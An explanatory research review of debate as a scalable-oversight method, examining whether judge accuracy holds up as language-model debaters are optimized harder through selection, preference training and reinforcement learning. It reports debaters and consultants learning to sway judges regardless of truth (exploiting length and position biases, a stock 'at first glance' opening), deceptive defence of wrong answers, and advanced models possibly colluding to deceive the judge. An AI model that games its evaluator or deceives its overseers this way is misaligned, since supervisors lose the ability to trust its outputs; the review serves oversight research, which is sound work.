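# Whether judge accuracy keeps rising when language-model debaters are optimized harder

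## What was found, and what stronger optimization could change

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising a language model whose work the supervisor cannot check. Two copies of the model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models. Each debater is rewarded for winning, and the hope is that the surest way to win is to be right. Most experiments since then have only tested whether judges pick the right answer after reading a debate. It is much less clear whether judges would keep doing so as training made the debaters better at winning.

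Developers now train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind of answer they rate highly more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. This problem can arise even when models are not superhuman. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) mentions a graduate-level physics problem, which takes expertise to check, and a literature review, which takes a lot of time. A second model rewarded for finding the flaw in the first one's answer might show the supervisor where to look.

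### One debate, from question to verdict

Near the end of an invented short story, Ines, a surveyor on a mining moon, burns the only map of a valley. The question is why she burns it. Answer A, the correct one, is that she wants to keep the mining company from finding a spring. Answer B is that she needs the fire to survive the night. Both debaters have the full story, but the judge has only the question and the two answers.

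The experimenter tells one copy of the model to defend A and the other to defend B. Each writes its opening without seeing the other's. Debater A quotes Ines on the company: "They would drain it in a year." Debater B quotes the narrator: "She could no longer feel her hands." In the next round, each debater can read the other's opening. Debater A quotes a line showing that the stove was already burning when Ines took out the map. Debater B replies that the remark about draining comes from a conversation weeks earlier, and that a hut can be freezing even with the stove lit. The judge thinks the stove matters more and puts the chance of A at 70%, so it votes for A. The experimenter checks the answer key and records a correct verdict.

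In this arrangement, which researchers call information asymmetry, the debaters know something the judge does not. It substitutes for the situation people worry about, in which the debaters are cleverer than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested the substitution because few systems in 2018 could outperform people at many tasks, and they described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

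Debate experiments usually take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts that average some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About half the questions form a hard subset. Most annotators got these wrong when they had 45 seconds to search the text, but annotators with unlimited time could settle on an answer. The experiments keep two of each question's four options, the correct one and the "best distractor", which is the wrong option that annotators found most tempting. They mostly use science-fiction stories, so general knowledge hardly helps. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judges were guessing at the start, with 91% of their opening estimates between 45% and 55%.

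Because the judge cannot see the story, a debater could make up a scene. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore gave the debaters a tool that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly, and told the judge to trust only verified quotations. They say their results hold only where debaters can offer evidence of this kind. They also concede that stronger models may one day differ from their supervisors in reasoning as well as in what they have read. Both limits matter when applying the result to mathematics or programming, where there is no hidden text to quote.

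To test whether the opponent contributes anything, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer, which is correct half the time. In the example, a judge might hear only about Ines's numb hands and not about the stove. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the listener hears from a single expert who may be misleading and cannot check what the expert says.

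### Winning and being right

The simplest measure of a debater is its win rate, the share of debates in which the judge sides with it. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so experimenters run each question twice with the sides swapped and average the results. They can compute a win rate without knowing the correct answers, which makes it an attractive training target because debate is meant to supervise work for which nobody has those answers.

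With many debaters it is convenient to turn win rates into Elo ratings, the skill scores used in chess. If one debater's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the formula for its expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A debater's persuasiveness is its win rate or Elo rating against other debaters, whichever answers it defends. An Elo gap of 400 points means the higher-rated debater has 10-to-1 odds of winning.

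Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer, so the experimenter needs an answer key to measure it. The standard method is self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself. Because neither side is more skilled than the other, any advantage for the correct side must come from the answer itself or from the model being better at defending true answers than false ones.

Khan and colleagues measured that edge by giving each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer. The honest advantage is the first rating minus the second. For example, a model rated 100 when defending correct answers and −100 when defending wrong ones has an honest advantage of 200 points. In self-play, the Elo formula predicts that the honest side will get 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%, of the verdicts.

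In this calculation, the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the honest and dishonest ratings. If training raises them to 400 and 200, the model has become far more persuasive and the judge is still right 76% of the time. If training raises them to 300 and 250, the model is also more persuasive than it was, but the honest advantage has shrunk to 50 points and the judge is right only 57% of the time. Greater persuasiveness therefore doesn't by definition make the judge more accurate. Whether accuracy rises with it has to be tested empirically, and the relationship could hold over one range of ratings and fail over another.

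### Three ways of strengthening a debater

Optimization pressure is how far selection or training has moved a model from its starting behaviour toward a higher score. Experimenters have applied it to debaters in three ways, which, as typically used, range from mild to severe.

Best-of-N selection is the mildest form of optimization. The debater writes, say, sixteen openings for answer B, and a scoring model picks the one it rates most likely to convince the judge. The debater's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change. Keeping the best of sixteen makes any particular argument at most sixteen times as likely, so a trick the debater would find once in a million attempts remains very unlikely to appear.

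Preference optimization changes the model's weights. The experimenter collects pairs of arguments for the same side, finds out which does better with the judge, and trains the model to make the better one more likely. Training usually includes a penalty that limits how far the model moves from its original version. Experimenters can repeat the procedure with pairs from the updated model, but in debate research they have done so only a few times.

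Reinforcement learning makes that loop continuous. The model writes arguments, the judge's verdicts determine the reward, training shifts the weights toward the arguments that scored well, and the updated model writes the next batch. An argument that was very rare at the start can become more common each time it earns reward, until it is routine. What the model learns on one question also carries over to others. The research group Arcadia Alignment uses best-of-N selection as a less compute-intensive substitute for reinforcement learning. It names the lack of carry-over as one limitation of the substitute, because training may favour "universal" ways of fooling a judge, which work on every question, while selection picks a winner for each question separately.

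This ranking describes how hard people usually optimize with each method. Outside debate, researchers often measure optimization by divergence, which is how much the optimized model's output distribution differs from the original's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that, for a given divergence, reinforcement learning both improves and degrades a model less than best-of-N selection does. It is dangerous mainly because it can continue for so long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that preference optimization can also be overdone, with quality declining as the model moves further from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that with any imperfect reward, true performance can level off or fall past a certain divergence.

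### The finding and the worry

In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that judges chose the correct answer more often when best-of-N selection made the debaters more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues found a smaller gain in judge accuracy after training debaters with preference optimization.

In a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on the preference-training experiment, called the upward trend in judge accuracy evidence that "if we keep optimizing the stronger AI, we'll be in good shape". Khan and colleagues more cautiously reported "weak evidence" that debate yields the truth when both sides play as well as possible. Their caution seems right, since both experiments optimized the debaters much less than long reinforcement learning would.

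With longer training, debaters may learn judge exploits, which are ways of winning the verdict whether or not the defended answer is correct. Some are already known. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for longer arguments, the debaters' Elo ratings rose because the judge model favoured length even where the arguments were no better. The researchers responded by imposing word limits. But such a fix only works for exploits someone has noticed, and a model that trains against one fixed judge for thousands of debates has many chances to find others.

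An exploit does not necessarily make the judge less accurate. If both debaters learn to write in the same commanding tone, the effect may cancel out, and the judge will decide on the evidence as before. Arnesen and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding an easy tactic that is equally persuasive for true and false claims should not improve accuracy. Accuracy falls when the tactic replaces evidence in the debate, or when the judge pays attention only to the tactic.

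Unlike consultancy, debate has an opponent who can counter attempts to exploit the judge. If debater B learns a trick, debater A has had the same training and gains by exposing it. The original proposal rests on a similar claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But a judge who is susceptible to the trick may also fail to be persuaded when the opponent exposes it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, obtained good results from reinforcement learning but still think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restrains the players. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also describe preventing judge exploits as an open challenge.

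### Does the judge stay accurate, or does the model improve?

The question "Does debate still work under harder optimization?" can be about whether the judge's verdicts stay accurate or whether the trained model itself gives better answers. Julian Michael drew this distinction in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, noting that research up to then had shown that a supervisor could become more accurate, whereas the eventual aim is to train more accurate models.

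The debate about Ines is an assigned-answer debate, in which the experimenter supplies two answers and tells each side which one to defend. The model never gives its own answer, so the debate can't be used to study the answers it would choose. One side is always wrong by design, and a judge who guesses will be right half the time, which gives a clean baseline for judge accuracy. In the original proposal, by contrast, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

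In a proposer-critic debate, one copy of the model, the proposer, must write its own answer to a question without being given any options. Another copy, the critic, attacks the answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. Arcadia Alignment treats this as the measure that ultimately matters. One practical reason to agree is that, as Irving and colleagues noted, a developer can skip the debate once training is finished and just use the model's answer. Judge accuracy matters more to someone who wants to use the verdicts, for instance to label data or to decide whether to trust a particular piece of work.

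Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy can move in opposite directions. For example, on 100 questions before training, the proposer might be right 60 times and the judge might give the right verdict 80 times. After training, the proposer is right 75 times, but the critic argues more aggressively, and the judge accepts only 35 of the 75 correct answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. With 35 correct acceptances and 20 correct rejections, judge accuracy has fallen from 80% to 55%, while proposer accuracy has risen by 15 points. Training can still have pushed the proposer towards correct answers, because a correct answer wins 47% of the time and a wrong one only 20%. If the critic eliminates the gap between those two rates, the reward no longer favours correct answers.

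Judge accuracy is also harder to interpret in this format. A judge who accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the proposer, so accuracy can rise to 90% without the judge contributing anything. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the correlation between the verdicts and the answer key, which gives no credit for accepting everything. The critic is rewarded when answers are rejected, so as the proposer improves, the critic spends more of its training arguing against correct answers.

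## Selecting the most persuasive of several sampled arguments

The finding that judges do better with more persuasive debaters comes mainly from experiments that Khan and colleagues ran in the winter of 2023–24. For their main results, they made existing chat models more persuasive without training them, mostly by best-of-N selection. The experiments used QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read.

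In the headline comparison, the debaters and the judge were all copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and each debater used the best of sixteen arguments. The judge picked the correct answer 76% of the time after debate, while human judges did so 88% of the time. The model judge scored 54% after consultancy and 48%, about chance, when it saw only the question and the two answers. With the full story it scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy without the story and with it.

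These numbers show that debate helped this judge, but not that stronger debaters help more than weaker ones. To test that, the researchers needed debaters of many different strengths.

### How the best argument is chosen

Suppose N is 16 and the debater arguing that Ines burned her map for warmth is about to write its opening. The procedure works as follows.

1. The debater, which has the story, writes sixteen different openings. It aims for about 100 words, and a filter rejects drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.
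2. The quotation tool compares every quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified.
3. A scoring model reads each opening separately. It has the question, the two answers and the debate so far, but neither the story nor the answer key. The opponent is writing at the same time, so a placeholder stands in for its argument: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. The scoring model has to answer A or B. The opening's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the debater's own side.
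5. The opening with the highest score goes into the transcript, and the program throws the other fifteen away.

The opponent goes through the same steps, and both debaters repeat them in each of the three rounds.

In the main experiments, the scoring model was GPT-4-Turbo, given nearly the same instructions as the judge. In effect, each debater tested its arguments on a copy of the judge and kept the most persuasive one.

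The placeholder is a weak point because most arguments look convincing against such a feeble opponent. In one example from Khan and colleagues, two candidate arguments for the same answer received probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. The scoring model can still rank them, but the ranking may be a poor guide to which would hold up better against a real reply.

The researchers also tried a method they call critique-and-refinement. A critic model with access to the story writes several suggestions for improving an argument, a scoring model picks the most helpful, and the debater uses it to rewrite the argument. Debaters using this method were more persuasive than unoptimized debaters but less persuasive than those using best-of-N. Combining the two methods was no better than best-of-N alone for the same number of calls to the debater model.

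### The tournament

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, the older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters used the first argument they generated, while others chose from as many as 32, used critiques, or did both.

The researchers ran a Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess in which each player meets opponents of similar standing. They stopped after four rounds and 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed to match every pair. In each match, two debaters argued 291 questions, then argued them again with the sides swapped, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers used the win rates to calculate each debater's overall Elo rating and honest advantage.

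The researchers then measured judge accuracy in self-play on 400 other questions. This was a sensible precaution. If they had reused the same questions, a few that happened to suit the stronger debaters' correct side could have raised both the ratings and the accuracy, creating a spurious trend.

The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judge accuracy also rose with the debaters' overall ratings.

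In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more from selection than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models are already good at defending correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their defence of wrong ones, including through deception.

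Part of this decline is arithmetic. Let *c* be the share of correct consultants whom the judge believes, and *w* the share of wrong ones. Since the consultant is correct half the time,

win rate = (*c* + *w*)/2 and judge accuracy = (*c* + 1 − *w*)/2.

If consultants win 90% of the time, the judge can be at most 60% accurate, which requires believing every correct consultant and 80% of the wrong ones. At a win rate of 100%, its accuracy is exactly 50%. Arnesen and colleagues object that the GPT-4-Turbo judge was overly inclined to agree, siding with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Consultancy was bound to do badly with such a judge. Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge has to reject one of the two debaters. The contrast between the two trends therefore somewhat overstates debate's advantage, though the rise in accuracy within debate doesn't depend on that contrast.

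### How hard the debaters were pushed

The table uses the tournament's win rates to show how much selection achieved. It compares pairs of debaters that share a base model and differ only in how many arguments they chose from. Each figure is the share of debates won by the debater with more arguments to choose from, according to three different judges. Of these judges, only GPT-4-Turbo had also selected the arguments.

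| Debater and number of arguments | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1, 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 against 8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 against 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

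Selection greatly improved the weakest model, whose 77% win rate corresponds to a gain of more than 200 Elo points. GPT-4-Turbo gained only about 24 points when the number of arguments rose from four to sixteen, and nothing when it rose from sixteen to thirty-two. Khan and colleagues suspect that it levelled off because they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, for the 32-argument version. But the versions with eight and sixteen arguments used the same temperature and were already almost tied.

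The first signs of a judge being fooled would likely appear at the top of the skill range, but the debaters there are mostly versions of GPT-4-Turbo with nearly equal skill. Arnesen and colleagues call the relationship between skill and accuracy "ambiguous" for models at the level of GPT-4. Ratings this close together would make it hard to see a clear rise, plateau or decline in accuracy.

Differences in skill came mostly from the base model, which Khan and colleagues describe as the strongest indicator of persuasiveness. Even when choosing from sixteen arguments, GPT-3.5-Turbo won only 42% of its debates against Claude 2.1, which used its first attempt. But selection could sometimes make up for a weaker model. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, Claude 2.1 with sixteen arguments finished fourth of the twenty debaters, while GPT-4-Turbo with no optimization finished eleventh.

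A trend across base models is weak evidence about what would happen if someone trained one model much harder. A better base model understands the story better and finds more relevant passages in it, which should help the side that the story supports, but rewarding a given model for winning need not improve its understanding at all. Khan and colleagues do show that accuracy still rises with win rate when they plot only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with different values of N, so selection seems to have contributed to the rise, though that plot still combines two models of different ability.

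Molloy, answering readers' questions on behalf of the project, called best-of-N a reasonable approximation of moderate reinforcement learning. He added that real training could optimize debaters much harder and produce a wider spread of ratings.

Chat models' reluctance to argue for falsehoods also inflates judge accuracy. Debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when told not to, which revealed the correct answer to the judge. The researchers rewrote their prompts to suppress concessions, and chose tempting wrong answers partly because debaters were more willing to defend them. They also tuned the prompts for Elo rating rather than accuracy, because a prompt that made the wrong side concede would have appeared to improve accuracy.

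Part of the honest advantage may come from the models' remaining reluctance to argue for wrong answers. Training a model to win would probably remove that reluctance. Selection already counteracts it somewhat, because arguments that concede get low scores, and it is mildly reassuring that the honest advantage grew anyway. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit models inclined to deceive.

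### Judges that took no part in the selection

Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to two held-out judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings for both, as it did for GPT-4-Turbo. This suggests that best-of-N did not mostly find tricks specific to GPT-4-Turbo, which should have worked less well or not at all on other judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill and separated strong debaters from weak ones most sharply.

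The table above shows the same pattern. When GPT-3.5-Turbo debated with arguments selected from sixteen samples, most of its gain carried over to Claude 2.1 as judge, and much of it to GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. Still, some of the gain seems specific to the judge that selected the arguments. Claude 2.1 with sixteen arguments dropped from fourth place to seventh when Claude 2.1 judged, and to eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues attribute such drops to differences in which arguments persuade each model.

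They also ran the test in reverse, keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and changing the scoring model to GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that hasn't been trained to be a chat assistant. Judge accuracy fell, and the link between skill and accuracy became weaker. Although the trend was strongest when the scoring model matched the judge, selection doesn't seem to have been uncovering weaknesses peculiar to GPT-4-Turbo. That should have made the judge less accurate, but selecting with GPT-4-Turbo made it more accurate. The comparison is rough because GPT-4-Base strongly favoured answers in a particular position, so it may have been bad at picking good arguments. The researchers also reused the Elo ratings from the original tournament instead of measuring new ones.

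Held-out judges can only reveal exploits that work on some judges but not others. All three judges here were chat models from the same period, and an exploit that worked on all of them would have gone unnoticed. Such exploits are plausible because the researchers found several biases in their judges before running the tournament.

### What protected the judge

The quotation tool was the most important safeguard, but at first the judge ignored the marks on false quotations. Khan and colleagues altered the marks on one side's quotations in debates on 150 questions, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. They then rewrote the judge's instructions to stress that unverified quotations deserve no trust. After that, accuracy rose when they marked the wrong side's quotations as unverified and fell when they did this to the correct side.

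One experiment tested how much the judge relied on quotations by comparing three kinds of debate, with GPT-4-Turbo choosing from sixteen arguments in each. Judges were least accurate when debaters could argue but not use the quotation system, since a debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Judges were more accurate when debaters could both argue and quote. They were most accurate when debaters could only quote, so on balance the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side.

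Persuasion and truth may have gone together in the tournament because selecting for persuasiveness also selected for evidence. Debaters that used best-of-N or critiques quoted more verified text on average, whichever model they were built on, and stronger debaters also tended to quote longer passages. The judge had instructions to value verified quotations, and a program made it pointless to invent them, so one of the best ways to win was to show the judge more of the story. Without those safeguards, selecting for persuasiveness might have favoured debaters who gave the more convincing account, whether or not it was true.

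The word limit addressed the judge's preference for longer arguments, which Khan and colleagues had measured by comparing arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words. Because of this bias, they couldn't tell whether critique-and-refinement, one of their own methods, had a higher win rate because its arguments were better or just because they tended to be longer.

The judge models also favoured answers in certain positions. Swapping the labels A and B could reverse a verdict even though the arguments stayed the same, and GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident both before and after the reversal. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias. The researchers therefore had every debate judged twice, once in each order. Averaging the two verdicts cancels much of the effect on measured accuracy, but it does not make the judge read more carefully.

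Giving debaters more rounds to rebut each other did not make judges more accurate, as theory would predict it should. In a test with up to six rounds, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was about as accurate after one or two rounds as after more, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became clearly less accurate after the second. Khan and colleagues think this often happened because the correct side failed to find the best quotations, while the wrong side became more persuasive as the debate went on.

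### Questions with no hidden text

These results all concern one kind of task. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 debated questions from ten standard benchmarks, with another copy of GPT-4 as the judge. Debate led to lower accuracy than having GPT-4 answer directly on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge having all the information, which lets it rely on its own knowledge and disregard the debate. These tests compare debate with no debate, so they don't show whether accuracy rises as debaters improve.

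Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined that question with untrained debaters across nine datasets in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), two years before the reinforcement-learning study mentioned earlier. They doubted that QuALITY was a good test of debate. They reasoned that if extra rounds don't help and quotations alone work better than quotations with arguments, judges may be benefiting from the quotation tool rather than the exchange of arguments. People who supervise very capable systems may not have such a tool.

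Three of the nine datasets were extractive, meaning the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Five were closed, with no hidden text, and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. In these, any advantage the debaters had over the judge came from greater ability. The ninth dataset combined text with images that everyone could see. One set of difficult science questions appeared in both an extractive and a closed form. In the extractive form, the debaters also received an expert's explanation of the answer, which they could quote to the judge.

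Kenton and colleagues ran their version of the tournament with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4 selection. Each debater wrote only an opening argument. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings spread evenly across the datasets, a much smaller sample than the earlier tournament's 40 matches of 291 questions.

On extractive tasks, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less, so there was little sign of a trend. All the debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage grew only slightly with rating on extractive tasks and showed no clear pattern on closed ones. Pooling all the tasks, Kenton and colleagues still report that stronger debaters lead to more accurate judges, though the effect is smaller than in earlier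 work. They say the original finding "may not generalise that robustly" beyond QuALITY.

They also tested selection directly by reducing the number of arguments from four to one, and judge accuracy did not fall substantially. They call this a mildly negative sign for training, because researchers use best-of-N as a stand-in for it. However, the test is weak because four is a small number to choose from and their method put less pressure on the judge than Khan and colleagues' did. They had the debater model itself compare the four arguments and pick the most persuasive, whereas Khan and colleagues scored each argument with a copy of the judge. The result shows only that this kind of selection did little, and more effective selection might still change accuracy.

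A later replication used 100 grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers generated a wrong answer and a faulty solution for each problem so that debaters could argue over two options. Seven models held one-round debates before four judges: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

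The same experiment suggests that persuasiveness depends on who is judging. As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with its larger sibling, Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last among the debaters, but the two Llama judges did not. If a debater's rating depends partly on whether it comes from the same model family as the judge, there is less reason to expect the rating to predict accuracy.

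Neither of these attempts provides much evidence about optimization pressure, because the mathematics replication compared different models without optimizing any of them, and only one of the five debaters in the tournament by Kenton and colleagues used selection. On some tasks, the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weak or absent even before anyone optimized debaters to exploit the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a later study with a similar set-up, reports somewhat more favourable results, which are consistent with the earlier finding that better models may make judges more accurate. It notes that previous studies had tested only a few models. It also assumes that the debaters will oppose each other, although advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

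Hidden text makes a difference because a stronger debater can always show the judge a better passage from a story the judge can't see. On a logic problem, the judge already has all the information, so the debater can help only by noticing something the judge missed and getting the judge to see it. Kenton and colleagues examined twelve logic debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, gave the wrong verdict, and found that the judge had made a logical error in eleven of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use it.

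*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a similar failure on code and logic problems in a proposer-critic format. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two model pairings where debate had no effect, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling answers apart, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had spoken. A more persuasive critic would not obviously have helped these judges, and might have led them to check even less.

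## Training debaters to defend assigned answers

Two studies trained debaters on two-answer QuALITY questions instead of relying on selection alone. Like Khan and colleagues, both compared judge accuracy with debater skill. As the debaters improved, accuracy stayed roughly level in the 2023 study but rose by four percentage points in the 2024 study.

### Fifty steps of reinforcement learning

Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train debaters built on Claude 2. Each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents or stay coherent over several rounds. A program marked quotations as verified or unverified. Radhakrishnan trained on 1,586 questions and kept 500 others for testing.

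The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities:

reward for debater A = logit(A) − logit(B)

reward for debater B = logit(B) − logit(A)

This difference is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives A over B. In the debate about Ines, where the judge put answer A at 70%, debater A would get a reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and debater B would lose the same amount. The reward keeps growing as the judge approaches certainty, so moving the judge from 90% to 99% adds about as much reward as moving it from 50% to 92%. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Radhakrishnan also added a score from a preference model, which estimates how much people would like a text, but later found that training worked about as well without it.

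The debaters' Elo ratings rose over the 50 training steps, and best-of-N selection on top of training raised them further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debater was learning to find the best evidence for its side. But judge accuracy showed no strong trend with Elo. Radhakrishnan blamed the limited abilities of models at the time and doubted that the result should count heavily against debate. That may be right, but the lack of a strong trend means that the debaters improved by similar amounts at defending correct and wrong answers, so the honest advantage hardly changed.

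### A better judge or better debaters?

The update also reports that judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. This gain came from training the judge, not the debaters.

In this version of the experiment, the judge was trained alongside the debaters. Given the question, the two answers and the two speeches, it was trained with supervised learning to assign a higher probability to the correct answer. Radhakrishnan saved copies of the judge after 0, 25 and 50 steps and measured each copy's accuracy with debaters ranging from the weakest to the strongest. A "blind" judge was trained on the same questions without the speeches.

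| Training step | Judge that read the speeches | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Since all three copies judged the same debaters, the 4.6-point gain reflects a better judge. The blind judge's accuracy was well above 50% from the start, so the answer options must have contained some clues, but training didn't make it more accurate on new questions. The other judge therefore can't have improved just by learning what correct answers tend to look like. It made better use of the speeches, which added about 6 points to its accuracy at the start and almost 11 at the end.

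Accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater. Full training also made the judge noticeably more accurate when the stronger debater defended the wrong answer.

Radhakrishnan said in reply to a reader's question that in early runs without judge training, the debaters learned to exploit the judge with simple turns of phrase that swayed it. A debater with the wrong answer would always begin by granting that the other answer might look correct at first glance, then claim that a closer look favoured its own. This stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too, plausibly because a judge that learns from the answer key can come to treat such an opening as a sign of the wrong answer.

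Reinforcement learning against a fixed judge produced an exploit almost as soon as anyone tried it with debaters. The fix required known answers, which debate is supposed to do without. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge and debaters together on tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and continuing to train the debaters on a new task. The 2023 experiments did not include that second stage, so they can't show whether a judge that has learned to resist some tricks would also resist the ones debaters discover after its training ends.

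### Preference training against a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues kept their judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so any change in accuracy had to come from the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. They did not use the standard model because its stated probabilities were overconfident, which made them a poor reward, and because its verdicts favored consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants were trained to persuade it. Roughly 10% of the human verdicts were wrong, but fine-tuning on them still made the judge more accurate and better calibrated.

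The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, adapted to read long texts. It first learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. People wrote 564 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the rest, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each. So before further training, the model had already imitated speeches selected for their quality.

To produce scored pairs of speeches for preference optimization, Arnesen and colleagues used what they call branching rollouts. Take the question about Ines again:

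1. The program picks one side as the target, say the debater arguing that Ines needed the fire to survive the night.
2. The target writes two different openings, while its opponent writes one. This creates two versions of the debate.
3. In each version, the target writes two different second speeches and the opponent again writes one. There are now four complete debates.
4. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer. Each second speech appears in only one debate and receives that confidence as its score. Each opening appears in two debates and receives their average.

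This yields three pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches. An opening that sounds good but gives the opponent an easy reply should score badly, because the judge scores it only after reading the reply. Running the procedure for both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs per iteration.

### The modified preference loss

The usual method, Direct Preference Optimization, records only which speech in a pair did better. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to use how much better it did. If speeches y₀ and y₁ have scores C₀ and C₁, they set a target probability for preferring y₀:

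P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and γ, set to 7 for debate, determines how strongly a difference in scores affects that probability. Scores of 0.70 and 0.40 give a target of 0.89, while scores of 0.70 and 0.65 give only 0.59. The usual method would treat both pairs as if the first speech were certainly better.

The model's own preference depends on how training has changed the probability of each speech:

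Q = σ(β[log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))]).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β is 0.5. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy between target and preference,

L = −P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q),

which is lowest when Q equals P. The full loss has one more small term, meant to raise the probability of the better speech. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign, which would lower the probability instead, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

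The main part of the loss stops changing the model once Q equals P. At that point, the difference between the two logarithms is γ/β, or 14, times the difference in scores. For scores of 0.70 and 0.40, the better speech should become e^4.2, or about 67, times as likely relative to the worse one as it was before training. For scores of 0.70 and 0.65, the factor is only about 2. Ordinary preference optimization has no such stopping point because its target probability is 1.

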